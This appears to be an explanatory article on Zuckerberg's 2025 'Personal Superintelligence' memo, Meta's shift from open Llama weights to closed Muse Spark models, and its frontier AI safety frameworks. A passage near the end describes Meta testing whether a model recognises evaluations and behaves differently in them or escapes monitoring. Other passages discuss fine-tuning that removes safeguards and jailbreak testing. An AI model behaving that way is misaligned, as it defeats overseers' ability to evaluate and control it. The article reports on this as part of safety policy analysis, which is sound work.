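# Mark Zuckerberg's "Personal Superintelligence" memo and Meta's retreat from open release by default

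## Meta's open models before the memo, and its February 2025 rules for withholding one

On July 30, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg published "Personal Superintelligence", a short public letter usually called a memo. Zuckerberg is the chief executive of Meta, a large AI developer that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He wrote that Meta would build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, and make it available to individuals. He also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his long record of promoting open AI. In 2026 Meta launched its Muse Spark models without letting anyone download them, and that August it returned to open release for some models. People still disagree about how much these decisions were driven by concern for safety, by money and by competition.

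### Weights, access and the word "open"

A trained language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, study it, and change its behaviour by training it further, which engineers call fine-tuning. Someone who only has access to the model sends questions through an app or a paid interface, and gets answers from a copy that the developer runs.

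Free access and open weights are easy to confuse, because companies describe both as making AI available to people. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, is free to use inside the company's apps, but its users don't get the weights of the model behind it. A closed model may be free and reach a billion people, while an open-weight model may be available to download from a public website and still need expensive hardware to run. They differ in how much control the developer keeps. A developer that hosts a model can filter its answers, ban a user or switch the model off, but it can't do any of this to copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

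According to Fortune (2026), Meta set out to distinguish its Llama family from the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which generally keep the weights of their best models private. The first Llama appeared in February 2023 under a licence for non-commercial research, according to The Stack. Llama 2, released that July, was the turning point. Its technical paper, *Llama 2* (2023), announced versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights) for both research and commercial use. By the time of Llama 3, which Meta released in stages in April and July 2024, the family had mostly caught up with its closed rivals in speed and accuracy, according to Fortune (2024). Llama 4 followed in April 2025.

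Meta calls these models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term for software, has objected since Llama 2. The definition forbids a licence to discriminate against particular users or fields of work. Under Meta's licence for Llama 2, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse, and no one could use the model's output to improve a competing language model. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation described Meta's offering as "resources available to some users under some conditions". In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, about the Llama 3 series, it complained that newer terms shut out people in the European Union altogether.

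The Open Source Initiative and Meta also disagree about training data. In October 2024 the Initiative published a definition of open source AI that requires developers to disclose information about what they trained on. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Meta did not want to publicise those details, at a time when publishers and authors were suing it over copyright. Meta spokesperson Faith Eischen responded that "there is no single open source AI definition", in remarks relayed by OODA Loop. "Open-weight" is the safer term for Llama because it refers only to the weights, which Meta did release.

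### Why Meta gave its models away

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", an essay published on July 23, 2024, alongside the largest Llama 3 model. In passages that Fortune later quoted, he argued that openness would serve the public by spreading the benefits of AI more widely and keeping power from concentrating in a few companies. He also explained why the policy suited Meta. The company did not make its money by selling access to models, he wrote, so publishing Llama did not reduce its revenue as it would for a developer that relied on subscriptions and usage fees.

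He had discussed the commercial side in more detail three months earlier, in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast recorded with host Dwarkesh Patel for the launch of Llama 3. Meta had once published its server and data centre designs. Much of the industry adopted them, suppliers built around them, prices fell, and by Zuckerberg's account Meta saved billions of dollars. He hoped for something similar with models. If Meta was going to spend tens of billions of dollars or more running models like Llama, and outsiders found a way to run them 10% more cheaply, the saving alone might justify releasing the model openly. He also wanted to avoid depending on other companies. Apple and Google decide what Meta may put on a phone, and he did not want a handful of AI companies to have the same control over the next generation of products.

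In that interview, Zuckerberg based his safety argument on an analogy with computer security. He argued that open source software gets safer because many people inspect it and everybody can install the repairs. Widely shared AI would similarly let banks, hospitals and governments defend themselves with systems as good as an attacker's. He was especially worried about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI" while others had nothing comparable. Patel asked whether biological weapons work like that, since a defender cannot patch a human body overnight. Zuckerberg conceded that he did not know whether everything followed the pattern, and suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training. This is a large concession, because his argument is strongest where defence can keep pace with attack, and that is hardest to assume in biology.

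### Openness was conditional from the start

In the same conversation, Zuckerberg told Patel, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would not publish a model if it changed in some qualitative way and Meta came to think releasing it was irresponsible. Asked what such a change might look like, he declined to name a behaviour. His test was whether Meta could mitigate a harmful behaviour after seeing it.

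Patel challenged that test because users can fine-tune away the safeguards of a model with open weights. "That's true", Zuckerberg replied. He said most people would use the model as it came, but some would act in bad faith and try to strip the protections out. He was still optimistic that Meta could keep publishing for the foreseeable future.

Zuckerberg also had a commercial condition. Asked whether Meta would give away a perfectly safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop, he answered, "As long as it's helping us". He said the decision would be trickier if the model became "more of the product itself", because Meta would then be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think the industry was in that position in April 2024. When Meta later held models back, it was therefore acting on the safety reservation, the commercial one, or both. He had voiced both fifteen months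 before the memo, and we cannot tell which applied just from the fact that a model was closed.

Meta had also announced a model without releasing it. In June 2023, a month before Llama 2, it introduced Voicebox, a system that could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording. Meta published a research paper and audio samples but withheld the model and its code, citing "potential risks of misuse" in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023). It did so even though its researchers had built a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. The Stack pointed to the danger of a fraudster phoning an employee in the boss's voice. The *Llama 2* paper explains in a footnote that Meta also trained a version with 34 billion parameters but delayed its release because there had not been enough time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.

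Meta made these decisions one model at a time, without a published rule. Toward the end of the interview, Patel said he wished Meta would write down specific findings that would lead it to withhold a model. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was focusing on more ordinary harms such as fraud and violence. The following month, at an international summit in Seoul, Meta and fifteen other companies promised to publish such rules.

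### How the Frontier AI Framework works

Meta kept the promise on February 3, 2025, a week before the next summit, in Paris. Its announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), declared that "open sourcing AI is not optional" and tied openness to American economic and military strength. The rules themselves, the Frontier AI Framework, are more cautious. They apply only to forthcoming models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence (Meta, 2025).

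Meta begins with catastrophic outcomes that it wants to prevent and works backwards to what a model would have to do to bring one about. An outcome qualifies only if it meets four criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to it, the damage must be devastating and on a large scale, people must be unable to achieve it with existing tools, and its effects must be immediate or beyond remedy. Six outcomes pass:

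- In cybersecurity, they are the fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them, and economic damage from automated fraud on a very large scale.
- In chemistry and biology, they are the spread of known weapons of medium impact to people with low or moderate skills, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to skilled groups, and the development by such groups of biological weapons with new capabilities.

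For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which set out how a particular kind of actor would use a model for an essential part of the work. The scenario for software flaws, for example, involves vulnerabilities that a team of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find. Meta then identifies the abilities a model would need and tests for those first. It continues training if the model lacks them, and otherwise investigates whether the model could carry out the scenario.

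The central test is whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, which Meta's appendix defines to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Below that threshold, Meta considers uplift, or how much a model helps someone carry out a harmful task compared with the tools already available. Meta uses the results to place the model at one of three levels.

| Level | When it applies | What Meta does | Who has access |
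|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Stops development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable one | Does not release it, and works to bring the risk down to moderate | A core research team |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Releases it | Depends on the release plan |

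"Stop development" begins with a pause, during which Meta asks whether some other barrier still stands between the scenario and the catastrophe. If one does, the company adds new scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again, and the model's rating may then drop to high. Development halts only if no barrier remains, and it can resume once Meta has found adequate safeguards.

A leadership team makes the final decision on release after reviewing the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once safeguards (Meta calls them mitigations) are in place. For any model below the critical level, Meta also weighs the expected benefits. Meta wrote that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", with the qualifier that releases will follow the framework's processes. This was a general intention and didn't promise the release of any particular model, so from February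 2025 Meta could withhold a flagship model without breaking any rule it had published.

### One model, two levels

The framework could also lead Meta to serve a model to the public but refuse to publish it. Suppose a new model gives an amateur significant help in finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. Meta runs it on its own servers, where filters catch most dangerous requests and staff can close the accounts of people who persist. Testers try to get around these safeguards and find that too little help gets through to be significant, so the model counts as moderate risk and Meta can offer it in its apps.

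If Meta published the same model's weights, the filters would stay on Meta's servers. The model would keep the refusals Meta had trained into it, but users could train them out, as Zuckerberg had admitted to Patel. Meta would therefore have to assess something close to the model's raw ability, which gives significant uplift, so the risk level would be high. Under its rules, Meta could host the model but not publish the weights.

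This is an inference from Meta's wording, since Meta never works through such a case. The phrase "proposed deployment context" is in the definition of the critical level, and the definitions of high and moderate have no equivalent. But elsewhere in the document Meta commits to checking whether risks stay within its thresholds under the "target release approach", and its glossary distinguishes deployment inside Meta's products from a full release for outside developers. It would be odd to assess those two identically. If the inference is right, the framework will restrict open release more than hosting as models improve, even if its text stays the same. That would give Meta a genuine safety reason to keep a model closed. Meta could also cite that reason if it had closed a model for commercial ones, and outsiders could tell the difference only if it published its assessments for both forms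 of release.

### Early criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, posted a critique the day the framework came out. He, too, took it to mean that Meta would keep a dangerous model's weights private but might still offer the model through an interface with reasonable protections. He thought the framework set a very high bar for the cybersecurity outcomes. He also doubted that the critical level would ever constrain Meta, because the company could always narrow the proposed deployment, or point to safeguards so restrictive that they would make the model much less useful, and then claim that the risk was manageable.

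The safeguards were another weakness. Meta lists four examples: fine-tuning, filters and response protocols for misuse, screening by sanctions list and location, and a staged release that gives the outside world time to prepare. It does not specify how well any of them must work. Fewer of them work for open weights, since users can reverse the fine-tuning and run the model without Meta's filters. Meta can still stage the release of open weights, but it cannot undo a stage once it has happened.

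A few days later the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but criticized the word "uniquely". It asked whether Meta's model would still count if another company's model could do the same damage. On a literal reading of the definition in the appendix, if two models can each carry out a scenario, neither is critical, because the scenario would still occur if either one did not exist. Stein-Perlman noticed a similar problem with the baseline for uplift. Meta measures a model's help against textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so each capable model that a rival releases makes Meta's next one look less dangerous by comparison. In the second version of the rules, in April 2026, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute".

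The Center also objected that the rules applied only if a model showed every ability a scenario required, so they would miss a model that helped with a single important step. The objection seems only partly right. Meta does look for the full set of abilities when it screens for the critical level, but its definition of the high level covers a model that greatly improves performance on key tasks, and one such task might be enough.

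Another complaint is that the rules deal only with misuse by people. The research organisation METR compared the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while several others also covered models that act autonomously or speed up AI research. Meta was one of seven companies that stated conditions for halting development, but it was not among the nine that had set out when and how often they would run their tests.

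The framework contains no number at which uplift becomes "significant". Meta says the science of evaluation is not yet robust enough to supply definitive metrics, so experts deliberate and senior managers approve the result. This explanation has some merit. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, likewise attributes the difficulty of setting thresholds to how little anyone yet understands the risks. Most of the policies in METR's comparison also lack firm numbers, though xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Still, without a figure to check against, an outsider could not show that Meta had put a model at the wrong level, and, as the Center for AI Policy pointed out, no American law required the company to follow its own rules.

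## What the July 2025 memo argues, and what it says about open source

Zuckerberg wrote the memo during an expensive attempt to catch up with other AI developers. On June 30, 2025, he told staff that he was combining Meta's research group FAIR, its AI product teams and the teams behind Llama in a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, would lead it with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI as part of the deal that brought Wang over. Zuckerberg also introduced eleven researchers recruited from rivals. Fortune, which obtained the message, reported that Llama 4 had performed worse than expected, that critics had accused Meta of publishing misleading test scores for it, and that the company kept postponing the largest version, Behemoth.

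Zuckerberg was already using the slogan "personal superintelligence for everyone". He promised staff that Meta would keep working on Llama and make a separate effort to reach the level of the best existing models within about a year. He did not mention open release or safety.

The public memo followed on the morning of July 30. Zuckerberg repeated its opening almost word for word to investors on Meta's second-quarter earnings call that afternoon.

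### From the farm to smart glasses

Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* is just over 600 words long. In it, Zuckerberg claims that superintelligence is "now in sight" because Meta has begun to see its AI systems improve themselves. He presents AI as part of a long history of technology freeing people from subsistence and letting them choose their own pursuits. He argues that progress has always come from individuals following their aspirations, so each person should have a superintelligence to direct. Because he thinks it would be most useful if it knew its user well, he expects people to use it mainly through devices such as glasses, which can capture what the wearer sees and hears.

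He gave his evidence for the first step only on the call. According to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), teams had adapted Llama 4 to build autonomous agents that helped improve Facebook's algorithm. They were doing so "in low volume", and Zuckerberg was not sure the work had contributed much to the quarter's earnings. The agents were doing useful engineering on Facebook's feed, not on Llama 4 itself. That is a long way from superintelligence, which he defined on the call as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". To connect the two, he argued that the forecasts predicting the fastest AI progress had so far been the most accurate. This is a reasonable argument about the whole industry, but it is based little on what Meta had seen in its own systems.

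Zuckerberg writes that 200 years ago "90% of people were farmers growing food to survive", but he gives no source or region. Our World in Data's *Share of agriculture in total employment* (2023) begins in 1801, but its long-run data cover nine countries, including Britain, France, Japan and the United States, so it can't show what share of humanity farmed in the 1820s. Hicks's short blog post, *Share of US labor force working in agriculture*, puts farming at 64% of the US labour force in 1840, 43% in 1880 and 1.5% in 2000. If the share fell as fast before 1840 as it did over the next 40 years, it would have been about 72% in 1825. So 90% is probably too high for the United States, though it may be closer for poorer parts of the world.

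The exact number matters less than the fact that most people who left farming took other jobs, which existed because machines could not yet do them. An AI that surpassed people in every way could do those jobs too, so the history is a poor guide to what would come next. Zuckerberg treats superintelligence as another step in the same trend and never considers this difference.

Zuckerberg offers no evidence that individual aspiration is how people "have always made progress". Science and medicine, two of his examples, have also needed institutions that pool money and coordinate large numbers of people. Meta's project is another example, since the company expected to make $66–72 billion of capital investments in 2025.

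The memo leaves out that people's aims can also conflict. On the call, Zuckerberg compared going without AI glasses to going without his contact lenses. He predicted that people without the glasses would be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" compared with those they worked with or competed against. If he is right, part of what a user gains is an advantage over other people, who will have to buy the glasses to keep up.

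### An assistant that Meta owns

Zuckerberg promises to put "this power in people's hands". Power over an assistant would include a say in at least some decisions about how it works, who reads the conversations, and what happens if the provider withdraws it. Someone can have access to a capable assistant and use it every day without any say in those decisions.

Meta has commercial reasons to keep them. Advertising brought in $46.6 billion of its $47.5 billion revenue that quarter, and Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 5% and on Instagram by 6%. He said new AI products would first reach billions of people and make money for Meta later. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, noted that the vision suited a company whose products keep people engaged and sell advertising.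 The knowledge held by an assistant that "knows us deeply" would be useful to advertisers as well as to the user.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had described the danger seven weeks earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*. His example of AI with the wrong aims is social media feeds. Their algorithms understand what people want in the short term and exploit it to keep them scrolling, against their long-term preferences. Altman competes with Meta and had an interest in criticizing such feeds. But his example shows that a system can know a great deal about a person without serving that person's goals, and Zuckerberg's argument depends on the system doing both.

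A year after the memo, Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026) that Meta's policies still allowed it to train on nearly every interaction with Meta AI, although the company had recently added an incognito mode. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay calls for a fully private mode that even Meta could not see into.

Someone who can't afford a tutor or a lawyer may still gain a great deal from a free assistant. Few individuals could run a very large open-weight model, but other companies, universities and governments could host it, so a user who distrusted Meta could switch to another host and keep much the same assistant. Users of a closed model can't do this, which is why the memo's brief remark on open source matters so much to its promise of empowerment.

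### The charge that rivals want humanity on "a dole"

Zuckerberg contrasts Meta with unnamed "others in the industry" who, he says, want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*, placed the passage alongside statements by OpenAI and Altman, the most likely targets.

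There is some basis for the charge. OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence, which it was founded to build, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman had also proposed something like the dole in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". According to the blogger minami's *Summary*, his plan was for an American Equity Fund to collect 2.5% of the value of companies and land every year and distribute the proceeds to all adult citizens. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected "whole classes of jobs going away". In a podcast interview that Lichtenberg (2025) covered six days before the memo, Altman agreed with almost all of the host's doubts about AI, though he remained hopeful about the future.

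Zuckerberg nevertheless exaggerates. OpenAI's definition describes what a system would be able to do, which does not mean that OpenAI wants to hand all work over to one. Companies would have paid the levy for Altman's fund in shares, making citizens part-owners of the economy, and he expected people to find new jobs.

The accusation of central direction is the least fair part. OpenAI's Charter includes a pledge to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman predicted that the technology would let individuals have more impact than ever. He raised the idea of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, and he expected developers to give people more control, "including open-sourcing more". By June he was calling for superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "extremely personalized". Nine days before Zuckerberg's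 memo, Fidji Simo, soon to head OpenAI's consumer products, made almost the same pitch in *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* (2025). She wrote that AI could "give everyone more power than ever", but admitted that it would eliminate some jobs entirely.

Altman and Zuckerberg did differ over who should set the limits, which would have made a better contrast than the dole. Altman wanted developers to first make sure AI systems pursue what people "collectively really want", then give users a lot of freedom within broad bounds chosen by society. Zuckerberg writes only about what people value in their own lives.

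Meta was also building tools to automate work. On the call, Zuckerberg predicted that every business would soon have its own AI, just as it has an email address, and said Meta was testing such agents in several countries. An agent that answers a shop's customers may well do somebody's job. If superintelligence can do most jobs, employers will want it whether or not its maker calls it personal. Unlike Altman, who had made a proposal, Zuckerberg does not explain how people would then earn a living.

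### What the open-source passage commits Meta to

Zuckerberg discusses sharing the technology in four sentences near the end of the memo. He writes that the world should share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible", then warns of "novel safety concerns". In the third sentence, which journalists picked out, he writes that Meta will have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". In the fourth, which begins with "Still", he returns to the case for sharing, arguing that a free society requires Meta to aim to empower people as much as possible.

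Neither the first nor the last of these sentences mentions openness, though both sound like a defence of it. People can share in the benefits of a model through a free app, and in the memo Zuckerberg proposes to empower them with a personal assistant that Meta delivers "across our products". A year earlier, in his open-source essay, he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes those words beside the new ones. In the memo he supports the same goals but doesn't make open release necessary to any of them, so Meta could publish every later model, or none, and be consistent with all four sentences.

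The word "choose" implies that Meta will open some things and not others. Zuckerberg gives no criteria for the choice and does not say who will make it. He does not mention Llama or any other model. He also leaves out the Frontier AI Framework, which Meta had published less than six months earlier for making such decisions.

That omission makes "novel" hard to interpret. If Zuckerberg meant the kinds of misuse the framework covers, they were not new to Meta, and he could have pointed to the framework's rules. If he meant something else, such as a system its developers cannot control, he was announcing caution about risks Meta had no published standard for.

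Zuckerberg also leaves unclear when the caution begins. He ties it to superintelligence, which did not yet exist. On a strict reading, he gave no reason to withhold the next version of Llama, or any other model well short of superintelligence. But readers could easily take the caution as a warning about Meta's next models, and nothing in the memo rules that out.

### What Zuckerberg told investors

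On the call, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked how Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its infrastructure spending. "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," Zuckerberg replied. He said Meta had always released some models openly and kept others closed, and that he expected it to continue doing both while remaining a leader in open source.

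He then described two trends. The first was that some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could practically use them, and Meta had to "wrestle with" whether sharing one was helpful or "really just primarily helping competitors". The second was that "real superintelligence" would raise safety concerns, and he referred to his note from that morning on this point.

In the memo, Zuckerberg gave safety as the only reason to be careful about open release. A few hours later, speaking to investors, he put a commercial reason ahead of it. The two reasons don't conflict, and he had voiced versions of both in April 2024, but the memo alone is an incomplete account of why Meta might close a model.

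Size alone is not a strong argument for keeping weights private. Publishing a model that is too large for most people to run does them no harm, and universities or hosting companies with enough hardware may still make it available to others. Meta released its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024 anyway. Size matters because of the second half of Zuckerberg's point, that when only well-funded organisations can run a model, rivals make up more of those who benefit. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* recalled that he had played down this worry in the July 2024 essay, arguing that in such a competitive field, opening one model did not give away a massive advantage.

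The costs had grown since then. The midpoint of Meta's forecast for 2025 capital spending was about $30 billion above its 2024 spending, and the company expected a similarly large increase in 2026. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, told analysts that generative AI would not be a meaningful source of revenue in either year. Zuckerberg did not say that these costs had changed his view of open source. But Anmuth had asked him directly about the connection, and the first reason Zuckerberg gave for holding a model back was one that would appeal to investors.

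### Shift, flip-flop or continuity

Press coverage that week mostly treated the memo as a change of course. Nolan, writing for Fortune, called it a shift and thought Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) said Meta might now play down its earlier strategy. A column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) went further and called the memo a "critical pivot" from open-source Llama to a product built on Meta's knowledge of its users. Engadget asked in its headline whether Zuckerberg was flip-flopping and concluded that he seemed to be preparing for a much less open superintelligence.

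Some reports claimed more than Zuckerberg had written. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* said Meta would no longer release its most advanced models. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) said he would keep superintelligence "under proprietary wraps". He had announced neither, and on the call he said he expected Meta to continue producing "leading open source models".

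Zuckerberg's claim of continuity is accurate in that Meta had never opened everything. But the models it had held back, the Voicebox speech system and one size of Llama 2, were minor exceptions, and it had made the main Llama models downloadable in each generation. Outside developers were worried about whether Meta would still publish its best general model, and his claim does not address that.

The clearest change was in Zuckerberg's reasoning about safety. In the 2024 essay, as Engadget pointed out, he argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives. In the memo, he cites safety only as a reason for care about openness and does not repeat his earlier argument. "Flip-flop" is a fair description of the change between the two published pieces. It is less fair to everything he had said, because he told Dwarkesh Patel about his reservations three months before the 2024 essay. In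 July 2025 he included them in a statement of company strategy.

Other critics found too little in the memo to interpret. Karpf (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, wrote that Zuckerberg had used 616 words "to say almost nothing at all". In om.co's *Decoding Zuck's Superintelligence Memo* (2025), the technology writer Om Malik placed it in a series of manifestos that included a 2012 letter to investors, a 2019 plan for private messaging and the 2021 turn towards the metaverse, and found the same formula in all of them. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* questioned how seriously Zuckerberg took superintelligence, and repeated a report that he told potential recruits how good a self-improving AI would become at recommending Reels, Meta's short videos. But it credited him with "one glimmer of foresight" for the passage on safety and open source.

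Meta's next releases would be better evidence of its approach to open source than the memo's wording. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was making good progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 while also working on a new generation of models, meant to push the frontier "in the next year or so". He did not say whether anyone outside Meta would be able to download them.

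## The closed Muse Spark models of 2026 and the reasons given for them

On July 14, two weeks before the memo, The New York Times reported that Alexandr Wang and a few other leaders of Meta's new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the most powerful of the open Llama 4 models, and developing a closed model instead. The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter, and *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025) summarised its story the same day.

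The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes Meta's answer in his commentary *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*. "Our position on open source AI is unchanged," a spokesperson said, adding that Meta expected to train "a mix of open and closed models going forward". The statement neither confirmed nor denied the talks about Behemoth, and it was consistent with any outcome. Siegler didn't believe Meta's position was unchanged. He expected the company to eventually keep its most advanced models closed and selectively open older and smaller ones.

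On December 10, Bloomberg published more detail in *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025), which the Los Angeles Times printed two days later as *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (2025). Kurt Wagner and Riley Griffin reported that Meta was working on a model code-named Avocado for the following spring, and that it might be closed so that Meta could control it tightly and sell access to it. Their unnamed sources described Wang as an advocate of closed models. They also said that Meta was training Avocado partly on the output of other models, a method called distillation, and that these models included Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen.

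### Muse Spark and the paid interface

On April 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. It was closed and arrived in spring, as Bloomberg's sources had predicted, although Meta didn't mention Avocado or distillation from rivals' models in its launch posts. In the main announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta described the model as "small and fast by design" and said larger ones were in development. Meta added Muse Spark to the Meta AI app and website immediately, and began extending it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and its smart glasses over the following weeks.

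Meta offered a private preview of the programming interface (API) only to "select partners", whose software could then call the model. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. In *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison described it as "hosted, not open weights" and noted that trying it on Meta's website required a Facebook or Instagram login.

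Meta gave no reason for keeping the weights private, either in the announcement or in a longer technical post, also called *Introducing Muse Spark*. Instead, it raised the prospect of later openness, in slightly different terms each time. The announcement said "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Wang wrote on X of "plans" to do so, according to eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*. Zuckerberg said on Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models, as Ars Technica reported in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). None of these statements included a date, and Zuckerberg's would be true even if Meta opened only a minor member of the family.

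Many developers saw the closure as a loss. The developer Addy Osmani quoted one commenter who said people working with Llama on their own machines had been "the face of the open source AI scene", and another who called the decision a major fumble that Meta could still fix. Osmani mostly agreed with the second. He hoped Meta would reconsider, but thought competition, safety and regulation gave AI companies reasons to be cautious about publishing a frontier model.

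Meta responded by selling access to Muse Spark. De Paola, Treacy and Walters (2026) wrote in *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* that developers had asked for "a way to build with it". On July 9, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and a public preview of the API for developers in the United States. This met the demand for access but did not address the objection about weights.

According to Quartz (2026), Meta had never before charged businesses for access to one of its AI models. It set the price at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Zuckerberg said this was roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. The gap was wider for output, where Meta charged between 9% and 17% of its rivals' prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists those prices as $25 for Anthropic's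 Claude Opus 4.8, $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Meta kept the same standard prices for the later Muse Spark 1.3, which also had a "contributor" tier at 10 cents for input and 20 cents for output, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*.

### New rules for judging a release

Meta published the second version of its safety rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, alongside the first Muse Spark. The previous version's test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under the new version, a model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model is critical if continued development alone could do so. It is also critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the danger in the planned deployment.

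Because two equally dangerous models can both be material factors, this largely resolves the Center for AI Policy's objection that they would excuse each other. Meta also partly fixed the shifting baseline that Zach Stein-Perlman had criticized. It now compares several cybersecurity scenarios with what attackers could do without frontier AI, but control groups in its uplift studies may still use existing AI models.

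The consequences of a bad rating became milder. For a critical model, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high-risk one, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The 2025 rules already let Meta release a high-risk model after reducing its risk to moderate, so the second change is smaller than the wording suggests. Under the new rules, Meta must define, implement and validate safeguards that achieve this reduction before it deploys the model.

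Meta added loss of control to its categories of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It uses the term for a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. For now, it tests for two ways this could happen. People could lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, for instance because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, or they could lose the ability to monitor it in use.

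The 2025 framework left release decisions to a leadership team. The new one makes the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible, and requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. That officer is Wang, who also runs the lab that builds the models and, if Bloomberg's sources were right, prefers them closed. Under the new framework, Meta must publish its rationale when it deploys a frontier model and update its safety report if it later moves that model from closed to open release, but it doesn't have to explain why it withholds a model's weights.

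Meta's language about openness also became weaker. In February 2025 it wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly. The new framework does not repeat that intention, and describes greater transparency as a benefit of sharing weights when sharing them is "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework". According to a note under its table of risk levels, final deployment decisions "may also consider additional factors" beyond the framework, which leaves room for commercial reasons, as the 2025 rules did.

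### Why open weights face a harder test

In a post about the new rules, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta said the same standards apply to open models, controlled API access and closed models. An open model has to reach the same level of safety under harder conditions. Readers could only infer this from the wording of the 2025 framework. Meta now states it explicitly and separately defines internal, limited, controlled, closed and open deployment.

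When Meta tests a closed model's safeguards, it assumes an attacker can only send prompts, including jailbreaks, which are designed to get around the model's refusals. For a model with open weights or an interface that allows fine-tuning, Meta also considers an attacker who can retrain it. To anticipate such an attacker, Meta trains the model in the dangerous subject and measures how capable it becomes.

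Under Meta's cybersecurity rules, the same model could receive different risk ratings as a hosted service and as open weights. Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences. If the model solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, given ten attempts at each, the risk is moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high for that kind of deployment and runs harder tests before deploying it. Breaking into a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm, for example, would confirm the high rating, as would producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in widely used software. For a hosted model, Meta runs the tests with extra software tools. For open weights, it runs them again after fine-tuning, which might raise the model's score enough to reach the threshold.

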